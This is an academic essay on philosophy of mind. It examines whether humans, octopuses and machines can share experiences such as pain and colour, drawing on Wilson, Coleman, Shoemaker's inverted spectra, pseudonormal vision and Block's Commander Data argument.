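Wilson (2009), in *Determination, realization and mental causation*, gives a better reason for adding a physical dimension. Her example is metamers, which are colours that look the same although the light producing them differs in composition. A mixture of red and green light, for instance, can match a yellow light of a single wavelength. The two have the same hue, saturation and brightness, so by the usual three dimensions they are one fully specific colour. But scientists who study metamers distinguish them by their spectra. Wilson concludes that colour can have further, physical dimensions, and that a property's dimensions may depend on which science studies it. A searing pain could then be fully specific in psychology and still have more specific forms in neuroscience.

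Wilson discusses two ways of resisting this in her notes. Funkhouser and Jill North suggested that "colour" in the science of metamers might refer to something different from ordinary colour. Laurie Paul suggested that a metamer might be a conjunction of an ordinary colour and the property of having a certain spectrum as its cause, which would make "metameric yellow" like "red and square". Wilson answers that nobody has given a reason for either suggestion, and that counting metamers as specific kinds of colour makes better sense of how scientists talk.

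Even if Wilson is right about colour science, her reply does not help much with shared feelings. Learning that two matching yellows have different spectra does not make either yellow look more specific. Similarly, a neural dimension could distinguish human pain from octopus pain in neuroscience without being a respect in which the two *hurt* differently. Wilson's reply shows that the brain-state claim may be defensible if dimensions can vary from science to science, but the feeling claim is about felt dimensions, which her reply does not change.

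Metamers also have something physical in common that explains why they match. Human colour vision depends on three types of cone cell in the eye, and two different lights match when each type responds the same way to both, so the difference is lost by the time signals leave the cones. Metamers are therefore not an example of one look with two unrelated physical bases. If anything, they suggest looking for a point at which the processes behind human and octopus pain have a common effect.

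Wilson has a further resource, which deals with the comparison to jade. She understands a property partly by its causal powers, meaning what it contributes to producing effects in given circumstances. A mental property's powers are a proper subset of the powers of each neural state that realizes it. Disjunctions fail this test. Take two properties P and Q that have different effects, E₁ and E₂:

1. The disjunctive property "P or Q" has the power to produce E₁ when P is present without Q.
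2. It also has the power to produce E₂ when Q is present without P.
3. P itself cannot have that second power, because P cannot be both present and absent.
4. So the powers of "P or Q" are not a subset of the powers of P.

By this test, "jadeite or nephrite" is not a determinable of jadeite, but pain could be a determinable of human and octopus neural states if those states shared a set of powers. The test improves on a bare list of realizers because it gives scientists something to look for. Kim later held that the realizers' powers differ so much that human and Martian pains belong to different scientific kinds. Wilson's account requires only some overlap, and wound-guarding and learned avoidance are plausible places to find it. An overlap in powers would bring an overlap in feeling if how pain feels is just a matter of what pain does, but Lewis and Block disagreed about that.

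In *Determining the Mental-to-Physical Relationship*, Coleman (2025) objects that Wilson's picture is less physicalist than she intends. Suppose a pain has a felt dimension and a neural dimension. If these are as independent as hue and brightness, neither is more basic than the other, and the result resembles a dualism of aspects. Wilson could avoid this by saying that the neural value determines the felt value. But then she has to explain why these neurons give rise to that feeling rather than another, which is the original problem of consciousness on a smaller scale. Coleman adds that if dimensions define kinds of property, then brain properties with a felt dimension are a different kind from the physical properties of rocks, which lack that dimension.

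### Turning the proposal upside down

Yablo treats having a certain neural property as a specific way of having a particular feeling. Coleman proposes the reverse, that having the feeling is a specific way of having the neural property. On Coleman's view, physical properties, as science describes them, are the determinables, and qualia are their fully specific forms.

Coleman starts from the idea that qualia seem to leave nothing more to specify. A remembered migraine does not seem to have been a vague pain that neuroscience could make more precise. But a description of a surface that explains why it looks green can always include more microscopic detail without any change in the colour we see. If the felt quality is more specific than the physical property, Coleman can explain some well-known puzzles. In a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, a scientist named Mary knows all the physical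 facts about colour vision but has never seen red, and she cannot work out what seeing red is like. According to Coleman, this is no stranger than being unable to work out that a figure is isosceles from the fact that it is a triangle, because nobody can derive a determinate (a specific property) from its determinable (the general property it falls under).

The same comparison explains how creatures with very different experiences could agree about physics. Someone who has seen only isosceles triangles and someone who has seen only equilateral ones can study triangles equally well. Likewise, two scientists from different species could study the same physical property even if the feelings that are its specific forms were quite different in each of them.

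The proposals discussed so far differ over what is general and what is specific:

| Proposal | General property | Specific forms | What a person and an octopus could share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill's suggestion | A broad physical type | Neural states | The physical type, which may be pain itself |
| Yablo's brain-state claim | Pain | Neural states | Pain |
| Coleman's inversion | A physical property | Exact feelings | A physical property |
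| The feeling claim | Pain | More specific feelings | Hurting |

On Coleman's view, a person and an octopus can share a neural property, suitably described, while having quite different feelings. The view does not by itself imply that these feelings have anything phenomenal in common, because the determinable they fall under is physical. It also means that two creatures can feel exactly the same only if they share a relevant physical property. Anything that has a determinate property also has its determinable, so if your exact throb is a form of some neural property, any octopus that feels that exact throb must have that neural property too. Coleman accepts that his view gives up multiple realization, which Yablo's view was well suited to capture.

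Someone could hold both Coleman's view and the feeling claim. A throb would then be a specific form of both a neural property and pain in general. This would break the rule in *Crimson brain, red mind* against more than one determinable, unless one of the two general properties falls under the other. A defender could reject the rule, but would still have to explain why certain forms of a physical property are all ways of hurting.

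The objection about dimensions also applies here, because neuroscientists describe neural states by their firing rates and connections, and do not describe them as also varying in painfulness. Coleman replies that physics and neuroscience describe only the structure of things, and that qualities fill in this structure as colour fills in a shape. He prefers to say that all physical properties have a qualitative side, which he thinks is arguably more elegant than making brains a strange exception. If those qualities are always experienced, the result is a form of panpsychism, the view that there is experience throughout nature. If they can exist without anyone experiencing them, the result is a milder view on which the basic qualities are not themselves conscious. Coleman offers the theory as one that deserves further attention, but it leaves open whether octopus pain is like ours.

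### Coarse and fine descriptions

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that Putnam's argument contrasts one kind of pain with many kinds of brain state only because it describes pain in less detail than brains. Philosophers count any animal that suffers from its injuries as being in pain, but they treat small differences in cells or chemistry as different brain states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neuroscientists classify brain states more broadly. For example, if damage destroys the part of the motor cortex that controls the thumb, neighbouring cells can take over. A philosopher may say that the same ability has a new realizer, but a neuroscientist who classifies brain states broadly need not count the change as a new kind of state.

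Putnam's example of hunger is not an obvious case of one psychological state with two physical bases if the psychological and brain states are described at the same level of detail. People and octopuses share hunger if it is described coarsely, as a state that makes an animal look for food and that goes away when it has eaten. But their nervous systems may be alike at that level too, since each responds to a lack of food by starting to search. An octopus's hunger makes it feel under rocks for crabs, while a person's makes him think about lunch, so their psychological states differ as well as their brain states when both are described in more detail.

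This weakens the argument from variety, though it does not show that a matching neural state always exists. It also risks making sharing trivial. A person and an octopus in pain are both in "some state of a nervous system", but so is a sleeping animal. Putnam's second condition guards against this by requiring a physical state that no creature incapable of pain could be in. A useful description has to cover the octopus in pain but exclude animals that are not in pain.

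Block's demand for a ground applies however finely we describe the pains. Suppose Bechtel and Mundale are right, and a closer look reveals two quite different experiences where we had seen one. If both still hurt, they share a coarse phenomenal likeness, and a physicalist has to say what physical likeness explains it. Describing the brains more coarsely could meet the demand, but only if the description picks out something that makes both animals hurt, not merely something they happen to have in common.

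A physicalist who accepts the feeling claim therefore needs more than a broad description that fits both nervous systems. If pain varies in intensity in both species, the physical property they share should also help explain why one pain is worse than another. Temperature is a property of this kind, since water and steel both have it and it determines which of them is hotter. Neuroscientists have not yet identified a comparable quantity for the pain of a human's burned hand and an octopus's crushed arm.

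## Inverted colours and partly shared experience

It is hard to separate how pain feels from what pain does, but the separation is easier for colour. Even if someone sorts blue cups from green ones as well as anybody, we can still wonder how blue looks to that person. Partly for this reason, Shoemaker (1975) switched from pain to colour in *Functionalism and Qualia*, and he developed a detailed account of how two creatures could share experience in general but not particular experiences.

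He started from a thought experiment of John Locke's. In 1689 Locke imagined that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. Both men have learned to call violets "blue" and marigolds "yellow", so they never disagree, and neither can enter the other's mind to check. Philosophers call this an *inverted spectrum*. In the most popular version, tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to everyone else, and grass looks to that person the way tomatoes look to everyone else.

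The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* explains why Locke was probably wrong to think that nobody could detect his case. An inversion stays hidden only if the colours are symmetrical, and human colours are not. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, so someone with yellow and blue exchanged would say that the most vivid "blues" are lighter than the most vivid "yellows". Exchanging only red and green avoids this problem but has another, because people can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow.

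Shoemaker replied that human colour experience might have been more symmetrical. A creature that saw only black, white and greys could have them reversed, as in a photographic negative. Ned Block also thinks it is enough that some possible creatures could have undetectable inversions, though others argue that every possible set of colours must be asymmetrical. In *Wittgenstein and Qualia*, Block says that the argument from inversion does not need an undetectable case. The question about sharing does not need one either. It requires only that two perceivers can see the same colours correctly and have different experiences of them.

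### Pseudonormal vision

Some people may actually have inverted colours. Nida-Rümelin (1996), in *Pseudonormal Vision*, drew philosophers' attention to this hypothesis, which vision scientists had derived from the genetics of colour blindness. She labels the three types of cone cell R, G and B, and each type normally contains its own light-absorbing pigment. In the simple model she uses, two channels compare the average stimulation of the cones (*r*, *g* and *b*) and send the results to the brain:

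- The red–green channel computes *r* − *g*. A positive value makes things look reddish, a negative value makes them look greenish, and zero does neither.
- The yellow–blue channel computes *g* + *r* − *b*. A positive value makes things look yellowish, and a negative value makes them look bluish.

Red–green colour blindness can arise when a person's R-cones contain the pigment that normally belongs in G-cones, or when their G-cones contain the pigment that normally belongs in R-cones. Either way, both types of cone respond identically to light, so the red–green channel stays at zero and nothing looks reddish or greenish. But one person could inherit both conditions. Each type of cone would then contain the other's pigment, and the two types would again respond differently from each other.

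The table shows what the model predicts for light from a tomato, using made-up levels of stimulation.

| Viewer | *r* | *g* | *b* | *r* − *g* | *g* + *r* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70 | 40 | 20 | +30 | +90 |
| Colour-blind, with G pigment in both types | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 | +60 |
| Both pigments exchanged | 40 | 70 | 20 | −30 | +90 |

The person with both exchanges gets the normal yellow–blue signal, but his red–green signal has the opposite sign. Tomatoes should look about as greenish to him as they look reddish to other people. He would still sort and name colours normally in everyday life, so vision scientists call such people "pseudonormal". Nida-Rümelin cites a 1974 estimate that they make up about 14 in every 10,000 males.

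This prediction assumes that exchanging the pigments leaves the connections between the cones and the channels unchanged. Nobody had tested that assumption in a pseudonormal person, and Ross points out that we do not know whether any such person exists. If the developing visual system instead connects each cone according to how it responds to light, a person born with the exchange could see red much as others do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia*, real cases of red–green inversion from this cause now seem unlikely.

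Nida-Rümelin's main argument does not require pseudonormal people to exist. She holds that a philosophical theory faces a serious objection if it implies that a hypothesis scientists take seriously is incoherent. She also criticizes David Lewis, who made "looks red" relative to a population, as he did with pain. On his account, grass looks green to pseudonormal people relative to their own group and red to them relative to the normal population. But vision scientists assume that one type of physiological state is responsible for sensations of red in everybody, which is a substantial claim about human beings. If "a sensation of red" means whichever state plays the red role in normal people, the claim is nearly empty, since it follows from there being exactly one such state.

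This is a problem for species-indexing as well as for Lewis. Indexing a word to a population can make it true by definition that two individuals have the same sensation, when researchers meant to find out whether they do.

### Shoemaker's two levels

In 1972 Block and Jerry Fodor had used inverted colours as an objection to functionalism. They added that if a state's functional role does not settle which feeling it has, perhaps the role does not settle whether it has any feeling. Shoemaker accepted that inversion was possible but denied that a functional duplicate of a feeling could lack all feeling. He reached a view with two levels:

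1. Similarities among a person's experiences guide perception. When two experiences are conscious together, or the person has one and remembers the other, their similarity tends to make the person believe that the objects perceived are alike. Differences between them tend to produce the belief that the objects differ.
2. This role defines what qualitative similarity is. The definition is not circular, because it mentions beliefs about objects and not beliefs about experiences.
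3. Similarity and difference in turn settle when two experiences have the same quality. Functional terms can therefore define what it is to have qualitative character at all.
4. If two qualities can trade places while the pattern of similarities stays the same, the pattern does not determine which quality occupies which place. Functional terms therefore cannot define any particular quality.

Shoemaker supports the last step with a story about a man named George, in which the spectrum is divided into six bands, A to F. One day George reports that bands A and F look as if they have changed places and turned end to end. Tests support his report, since he now easily distinguishes shades on either side of the border between A and B that he used to confuse. Later the same thing happens to B and E, and finally to C and D. After the third change, George's judgments of similarity are exactly what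 they were at the start. The structure of his experience is back to normal, but the qualities in it have moved. He says that every colour looks the way its opposite used to look, and there was behavioural evidence for each change along the way.

The story works only for colours that are more symmetrical than ours, but it explains how a real difference in quality could have no effect on how a person now sorts colours.

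Something other than functional role must then determine the particular qualities, and Shoemaker proposed that the realizers do. *Interpersonal comparisons of phenomenal character* (Speaks 2009) presents this as the assumption that comparing two people's experiences depends on comparing their realizers. On this assumption, if the states that realize two people's experiences of red are relevantly alike, red looks the same to both.

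### The argument that some feeling must be present

The upper level depends on Shoemaker's argument against "absent qualia", the supposed possibility that a state could have the same functional role as a pain but no feeling. Pains make people believe that they feel a certain way, so a state with the same role would produce the same beliefs and behaviour. If all this evidence could be present without any feeling, Shoemaker asks, how do any of us know that we feel anything? A feature that made no difference to what a state causes would be unknowable and could hardly be what people are talking about when they say how they feel.

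This argument has a gap, because my pain may cause my belief that I am in pain even if something else could cause the same belief in another system. The fact that a metal slug can work a vending machine does not show that a coin's metal does nothing when someone pays with a coin. In Block's best-known example, which relies on this gap, a billion people in China use radios to run an artificial body for an hour, and together they are functionally equivalent to a human mind (Pautz and Stoljar, *Introduction*). Block thinks there is reason to doubt that the system feels anything. If it does not, a functional definition of having qualitative character is too broad.

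Shoemaker can reply that the system would have the same introspective evidence as we do. That is a reason to take its feelings seriously, but it doesn't prove that it has any. His claim that function fixes whether a system has feelings at all is therefore less secure than his claim that function does not fix particular colour qualities, which even Block accepts.

### What functional duplicates would share

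If Shoemaker is right about both levels, a creature functionally identical to a human being but with quite different realizers for its states would have experiences with some qualitative character. None of them need have the same particular character as any human experience. Shoemaker calls such qualities "alien" in *Introspection and Phenomenal Character*. A person with inverted colours experiences the same qualities as everyone else but in response to different objects, whereas an alien perceiver has no colour experiences like ours.

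The table applies the two levels to three comparisons with an ordinary human being.

| Other creature | Realizers | What the two share |
|---|---|---|
| A person with inverted colours | The same states, with different colours causing them | The same particular qualities, in response to different objects |
| A functional duplicate made of other materials | Different in whatever way affects quality | Qualitative character in general, and the pattern of similarities |
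| An octopus whose experiences guide it in telling objects apart | Different in whatever way affects quality | Qualitative character in general |

The qualification about realizers matters because very different nervous systems might still share the relevant physical property, as Kim's temperature example suggested. Shoemaker's view implies that the duplicate's blue is alien only if the two brains differ in a way that affects how blue looks, and a functional theory cannot identify which differences have that effect.

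Shoemaker gives the most fully worked-out account of a shared phenomenal determinable. The determinable is having qualitative character, and its determinates are the particular qualities. He also explains what having qualitative character consists in and what fixes its specific forms.

His account of seeing blue uses the same structure. Roughly, a person sees something as blue when a blue object puts him in the state that blue things normally cause in him at that time, and he believes as a result that something blue is there. The person must have a range of such states whose similarities to one another correspond to the similarities among colours. The account requires that some quality play this part, but it doesn't specify which one.

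But the account does not yet pass Funkhouser's test, which requires determinates of one determinable to differ along the same dimensions. Shoemaker defined similarity only for experiences that one subject can compare. On this definition, my blue is more similar to my violet than to my yellow, but the similarity between my blue and the duplicate's blue is undefined. Each of us could therefore have experiences ordered by similarity without any single order containing both sets.

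Shoemaker suggested a way around this difficulty. If two people could fuse into one person who remembered both of their pasts, that person could compare the colours directly. This makes sense of comparison between people if fusion is possible. It is harder to apply to a human being and a duplicate made of other materials, because joining them might change the states whose qualities we wanted to compare. Shoemaker also noted that his account of similarity suited perception, and that extending it to pain might require treating pains as impressions of bodily injury. An octopus's pain might fit that description, but the account still has to be extended to pain.

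### Kriegel's common element

In *Subjective Consciousness* (2009), Uriah Kriegel suggests a different common element. When I look at a clear sky, there is a bluish way it is like for me to see it. Kriegel distinguishes the *qualitative character* of this experience, which is the bluishness, from its *subjective character*, or "for-me-ness", which is its being *for me*. The bluishness would be missing if I looked at grass, but the for-me-ness remains whatever I look at. He thinks that qualitative character makes an experience the kind of experience it is, while subjective character makes it a conscious experience at all.

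On this view, a person and an octopus could share for-me-ness even if their experiences had no qualitative character in common. They would share it because each one's experiences are for the subject who has them.

Shoemaker and Kriegel divide experience differently. For Shoemaker, a particular quality is a way of having qualitative character, so qualitative character is not something added to it. Kriegel holds that for-me-ness is present alongside the bluishness and does not become more specific when the sky turns red. For-me-ness is therefore less like colour in general than like the shared component that Johnson denied red and blue have.

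Such a component, if it exists, would explain what very different experiences share. But some philosophers attend to their experience of the sky and find only the sky and its colour, with no further element of the experience being for them. Kriegel also explains for-me-ness by saying that a conscious state represents itself, and it is not obvious that an octopus's states do this. Shoemaker's condition seems easier for an animal to meet, since it requires only that similarities among the animal's experiences lead it to treat objects as alike.

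### Comparisons within one subject

One response to the difficulty of comparing different people's experiences is to deny that there is anything to compare. Shoemaker calls this the "Frege–Schlick view", after the logician Gottlob Frege and the philosopher Moritz Schlick. On this view, I can sensibly say that red looks the same to me today as it did yesterday, but not that it looks the same to me as it does to you. Schlick was a logical positivist, and the positivists held that a claim nobody could verify was meaningless, but the view does not have to rest on that theory of meaning.

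In "The Inverted Spectrum" (1982), Shoemaker argued that one person's colour experience could differ from other people's throughout life. He began with a case from Wittgenstein, in which a man wakes up and says that he sees everything red as blue and everything blue as red. If this can happen, the man's experience can differ from his neighbours' for part of his life, because he has changed and they have not, so he cannot have matched them both before and after. Shoemaker saw no reason why it could not differ for his whole life.

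The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the argument into four steps:

1. A person's colours could invert overnight.
2. He could then relearn the colour words while remembering how things used to look.
3. He could next forget how things used to look, so that he behaved as he would have if he had only lost his memory.
4. Someone else could have been in this final condition from birth.

Critics such as Daniel Dennett doubt the middle of this story. They see no reason to suppose that the man's colours are still inverted once he uses colour words spontaneously and has no sense that anything is wrong. A defender of the Frege–Schlick view can object to the end of the story instead, admitting that the man's experience changed but denying that it ever matched or failed to match his neighbours'. In response to Shoemaker's argument, she needs to explain why a real difference within one life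 could not also exist between two lives, but the argument does not show that she is contradicting herself.

Robert Stalnaker gave her an explanation in "Comparing Qualia Across Persons" (1999). As Speaks presents it, talk about phenomenal character is talk about relations among one subject's experiences, not about a property that each experience has by itself. Stalnaker compares this to a relational theory of space, on which a thing's location is just its relation to other things. If two universes had no spatial connection, it would make no sense to ask whether a star in one was in the same place as a star in the other.

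His other comparison is with economists' measures of preference. A utility scale can show that I prefer tea to coffee by more than I prefer coffee to water. But its zero and units are arbitrary, so my score of 10 for tea and your score of 5 do not show that I enjoy tea more than you do.

Stalnaker also thinks that what he calls "Shoemaker's paradox" supports his view. It arises from using a person's ability to notice differences as the standard for comparisons within one life, and physical realizers as the standard for comparisons between people. Suppose that tomatoes always put Ann's brain in state X and Ben's in state Y, and that this counts as a difference in how red looks to them. Carl's brain switches from X to Y overnight, but the rest of his brain, including his memory, adjusts so that he notices nothing. Then:

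- Carl's experience of red on Monday matches Ann's, because both have X.
- His experience on Tuesday matches Ben's, because both have Y.
- His experiences on the two days match each other, because he notices no difference.
- So Ann's experience matches Ben's, which contradicts the starting assumption.

Stalnaker would give up comparisons between different people's experiences. Lycan (2007), in *Stalnaker on zombies*, sides with Shoemaker on whether such comparisons make sense, but does not argue the point there. Speaks describes another option, on which we know how an experience seems to us, even if we can't easily put it into words, and another person's experience has the same character if it seems that way to her. Whether the two experiences have the same realizer is then a separate question.

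I would reject the third match. If Carl's memory changed along with his experience, his failure to notice a difference is poor evidence that there was none. Rejecting that match still allows comparisons between people, though we still need to say what would make those comparisons true.

Even if the Frege–Schlick view is right and two subjects' colours are not comparable, each subject can still have experiences that resemble one another, just as two people whose utilities are not comparable still both have preferences. An octopus and a human could have that much in common. But the view excludes a common dimension along which their pains differ as pains, so on Funkhouser's account those pains cannot be two determinates of one phenomenal determinable.

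### Variation among people with normal vision

On the Frege–Schlick view, comparing experiences makes sense only within a single subject, so asking whether two people's toothaches feel alike makes no more sense than asking whether a person's pain feels like an octopus's. Someone who wants to allow the first comparison but not the second needs an argument that applies only between species, and ordinary human colour vision makes such an argument harder to find.

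Block collected evidence that colour vision varies between people in "Sexism, Racism, Ageism and the Nature of Consciousness" (1999), which Pautz and Stoljar quote at length. One test uses an anomaloscope, an instrument with which a person adjusts a mixture of red and green light until it matches yellow or orange light. A match that satisfies one person can look wrong to another. When men match a mixture to orange, women tend to find the result too red or too green.

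The causes lie partly in the eye. Genetic differences affect which wavelengths people's cones respond to most strongly. Deeb (2005), in *The molecular basis of variation in human color vision*, traces some of this variation to a very common difference in one gene, which gives people one of two slightly different red pigments. Block adds that the pigment covering the central retina varies with age and skin colour, and that the amount of light absorbed before reaching the retina also varies with age. He chose examples involving sex, race and age to discourage the reply that one group sees colours correctly and the others have defective vision.

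Other evidence concerns "unique green", the green that looks neither bluish nor yellowish. In a 1968 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leo Hurvich and colleagues found that 50 people placed it at wavelengths from 490 to 520 nanometres. This is a wide range, because a light only 15 nanometres from a person's unique green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person. Shoemaker counts such variation as a real, detectable form of spectrum inversion. In *Jack and Jill have shifted spectra* (1999), Block calls it "shifted spectra", which are less dramatic than inverted spectra but support some of the same philosophical conclusions. Even *Shoemaker on Qualia, Phenomenal Properties and Spectrum Inversions* (2006), a critique of Shoemaker's theory of colour perception, accepts that functionalists have to account for these shifts.

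Block himself argued against the theory that an experience's phenomenal character is nothing more than how it represents the world. He thinks that if a chip looks pure blue to Jack and greenish blue to Jill, and neither misperceives it, their experiences can represent the same colour and still differ in character.

Judgments of unique green are more direct evidence of how colours look than anomaloscope matches, which show which lights a person can tell apart. Two people could differ in their matches without differing in how green looks to them. People's unique hues do not correlate with their anomaloscope matches, so differences in cone pigments probably do not explain both. The visual system also compensates for some differences in the eye, which helps keep colours looking stable as the lens ages. A defender of the Frege–Schlick view would add that the experiment compares only which light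 each person finds neither bluish nor yellowish, and does not test the assumption that the resulting greens look the same to everyone.

If we accept comparisons between people, the shifts fit a shared determinable well. Jack's experience of one green light can be like Jill's experience of a slightly different one, and their experiences of the same light differ slightly in hue. Although the two people differ physically, the difference between their experiences has a size and a direction.

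For the species-indexed view, the shifts are real examples of the narrowing that Block traced from pain to "Ned-pain-now". Two brothers could belong to different physical kinds because they inherited different red pigments, and a woman might belong to one kind at twenty and another at seventy. If the kinds can be broader, so that people with different eyes still count as alike, defenders of the view need to explain why the kinds should be exactly as broad as a species.

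Much of the variation that Block describes arises in the eye, before signals reach the brain, so a defender can reasonably reply that Jack and Jill may have the same range of brain states and colour qualities, with slightly different lights producing each one. Their situation would then resemble inverted colours more than alien ones, and human beings could still form a group within which experiences are comparable. But this reply explains the sharing by common brain states rather than by membership of the species. The group could therefore exclude a person whose visual cortex had developed very differently and include an animal that had the relevant states.

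## Commander Data and human phenomenality

If two people can share an experience because they have brain states in common, the hardest case is a creature that behaves as we do but has none of our brain states. Block (2002) built an argument around such a creature, Commander Data, in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*. Data's states differ from ours only in what realizes them and in the finer details of their function. Octopuses are a more complicated case because their mental states differ from ours more broadly in function, as well as in what realizes them.

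The "Hard Problem" of consciousness is to explain why a given brain state is the basis of one feeling and not of another, or of none. It could puzzle someone with no idea that other people exist. The Harder Problem concerns other minds, and it arises for anyone who accepts two views:

- *Phenomenal realism*: consciousness is real, and nobody can define it from the armchair in terms of function, thought or representation. There may therefore be facts about who is conscious that we cannot discover, even when we know how every creature functions.
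- *Naturalism*: until we learn otherwise, we should assume that consciousness has a scientific nature, and that any likeness between conscious states has one too.

Block accepts both. He does not try to refute either, but argues that they "do not fit together comfortably".

### A merely superficial double

Commander Data is an android in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. In one episode a court must decide whether a scientist may switch him off and take him apart without knowing how to put him back together. Block borrows the character, ignores the fact that he reasons better than people and has weaker emotions, and redefines him by four conditions:

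1. Data is a *superficial functional isomorph* of human beings. For every mental state, sensory input and action that common sense recognizes in us, he has a counterpart, and the counterparts cause one another in the ways that common sense recognizes. He moans when injured, in the circumstances in which people moan.
2. He is *merely* a superficial isomorph. We have no reason to think he resembles us beyond what this likeness requires. Common sense does not include the law that a stronger stimulus has to change by more before people notice, so Data need not obey it. Nor have we any reason to think that his states and ours have a physical property in common that could be the basis of a shared feeling, unless we count "either his realizer or ours" as a property.
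3. His realizers have nothing in common with our brain mechanisms that we do not also share with mindless things such as toasters. We can imagine that they are etched silicon chips.
4. No part of Data is itself a functional isomorph of a human being whose activity keeps the whole system going.

The third and fourth conditions exclude features that would make it too easy to deny that Data feels anything. Suppose the pain role in some android were played by a state that, in us, regulates the pituitary gland without our feeling anything. This would weaken our reason for thinking that the android felt pain, though it would not prove that the android felt nothing, since the state would have different surroundings in its body. The fourth condition excludes systems like the billion people with radios who run an artificial body. If anyone points out another feature that would make this denial too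 easy, Block will add a condition to exclude it.

### Four premises

Block's argument is about adequate evidence, by which I mean evidence good enough for knowledge, though not for certainty. It has four premises:

1. We have no reason to believe that all the possible realizations of our common-sense functional organization, and nothing else, share a deep physical property. For all we know, then, a creature like Data could exist.
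2. Sharing our functional organization is a reason to think that a creature is conscious, but we could learn something that cancels this reason without casting any doubt on the organization.
3. A fundamentally different physical make-up is not by itself adequate evidence that a creature lacks consciousness.
4. We have no idea what would be adequate evidence that a creature like Data is conscious, or that he is not.

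The pituitary case supports the second premise, because the discovery about the android's insides leaves its functional organization intact. People who define consciousness by function will reject this premise. They think functional evidence can be undermined only by showing that the function was never there, as when a voice turns out to be a recording.

Someone might object to the third premise on the grounds that like effects have like causes. Our feelings help to cause our behaviour, so if Data behaves as we do, feelings should help to cause his behaviour too. Block replies with the example of two computers that carry out the same computations, one using electricity and the other using moving fluid. The fluid helps to cause the second machine's behaviour, but nobody would infer that the first must contain fluid.

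The fourth premise is the boldest, and Block admits that he has nothing he would happily call an argument for it. Using a word that Nida-Rümelin suggested, he calls Data's consciousness "meta-inaccessible", meaning that we lack both adequate evidence about it and any conception of what such evidence would be. John Searle had said that it is an empirical question whether a machine made of beer cans, for example, has the powers of a brain that matter for consciousness. Block agrees that it may become one, but points out that nobody can now describe a test that would settle it. A science of consciousness has to start from human beings and animals with similar nervous systems. To extend it to creatures like Data, we would need to include some of them among our examples, which we could not do without already knowing whether they were conscious.

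Block argues that scientists could not settle whether Data is conscious by finding the laws of human consciousness and checking whether he obeys them. One candidate is the power law, on which the felt strength of a stimulus is proportional to its physical strength raised to some exponent. If the exponent for a certain light were 0.5, the light would have to be four times as strong to look twice as bright. The law also holds for how full people's mouths feel when experimenters put wads of paper in them. If Data's reports did not fit the law, he might not be conscious, or the law might describe how human brains realize consciousness and not consciousness itself. On Block's view, we cannot settle whether Data is conscious without settling what the law describes, and we cannot settle what the law describes without settling whether Data is conscious. Data is bound to break some of our laws, because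 machines that compute the same things by different means always differ in details such as their speed and how they break down.

In *Hard, Harder, Hardest*, Balog reaches a similar result without such an exotic example. Suppose a neural state N occurs in people exactly when they have a certain feeling. Whenever N occurs, so do the functional states it realizes, and in people some of these may also occur only with the feeling. Say F₁ is a functional state found in people and fish, and F₂ is a more abstract one found in people, fish and robots.

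| If the feeling is | People have it | Fish have it | Robots have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Yes | No | No |
| F₁ | Yes | Yes | No |
| F₂ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Experiments on people cannot show which row is correct, since N, F₁ and F₂ always occur together in them. Balog notes that dualists are equally unable to say which species feel what. But this ignorance is more embarrassing for physicalists, who think that the physical facts fix all the others. Balog's example also raises the worry that reference is indeterminate, because our word for the feeling may not pick out just one of the three states.

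### One phenomenality or several

Kim's local reductions could avoid the problem. If human thought and robot thought have very different realizers, Kim would say that the real sciences of thought are the separate sciences of those realizers, and that "thought" is only a convenient word for what they study. On this view, nobody needs to find what the two kinds of realizer have in common.

As Pautz and Stoljar explain, Block counts Data as intelligent and as having beliefs and desires, because Data has the right computational and functional properties. But he thinks we should not be satisfied with one science of human phenomenality and another of machine phenomenality. He says that what they share, phenomenality, is "something real and not merely nominal", so it must have a scientific basis of its own.

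Block thus resists the view that human phenomenality and machine phenomenality are two properties with one name, as jadeite and nephrite are two minerals called "jade". He objects to the idea that once each kind of creature has its own science, no scientific question remains about what they share. The phrase "human phenomenality" can also be harmless. A neuroscientist who works only with people studies human phenomenality in the sense in which a cardiologist studies human circulation, and Block does not object to that use.

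His reason comes from what the word "phenomenality" means. A liquid on another planet that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up is not water, but Martians' feelings are still feelings even if their physical basis differs from ours. There is something it is like to have them, which is already one way Martians and humans are alike.

The argument concerns what would follow if a machine were conscious, and does not assume that any machine is. It depends on the claims that the overlap would be real and that whatever is real in this way has a scientific basis. Someone who holds the species-indexed view will deny the first claim and treat "phenomenality" as merely a shared name, so the argument does not refute that view.

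Phillips (2022), reviewing the collection *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, raises an objection to the second claim. Perhaps consciousness is like being witty or garish, which are real properties but not scientific kinds. Nobody expects neuroscience to find what all witty remarks have in common. If consciousness is similar, Data could share it with us even though no science covers both him and us. Block can allow for this, since his naturalism is only a starting assumption that evidence could overturn. But the comparison is awkward for a phenomenal realist, because whether a remark is witty plausibly depends on how an audience responds to it, while whether a headache hurts does not seem to.

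### Disjunctivism and superficialism

A physicalist who wants to allow that Data is conscious must say what physical basis he and we could share, although the case seems designed to leave none. Block finds two that it does not exclude:

- *Disjunctivism*: consciousness is a physical state, but a disjunctive one by the standards of physics. What Data shares with us is having either his electronic realizer or our electrochemical one.
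- *Superficialism*: consciousness is the common-sense functional organization that Data shares with us. The superficialist offers this as an empirical discovery about consciousness and not as a definition of the word, and so can still be a phenomenal realist.

Block thinks either view could be true, but that we could not have good enough reason to believe either one. This judgment depends on his account of why scientists accept that one thing is identical to another. We think freezing is the formation of a lattice of H₂O molecules because this identity helps explain facts such as why ice floats. The lattice takes up more room than the jumble of molecules in liquid water, so ice floats. If freezing were only correlated with the formation of a lattice, we would have explained why something correlated with ice floats on something correlated with water, but not why ice floats on water.

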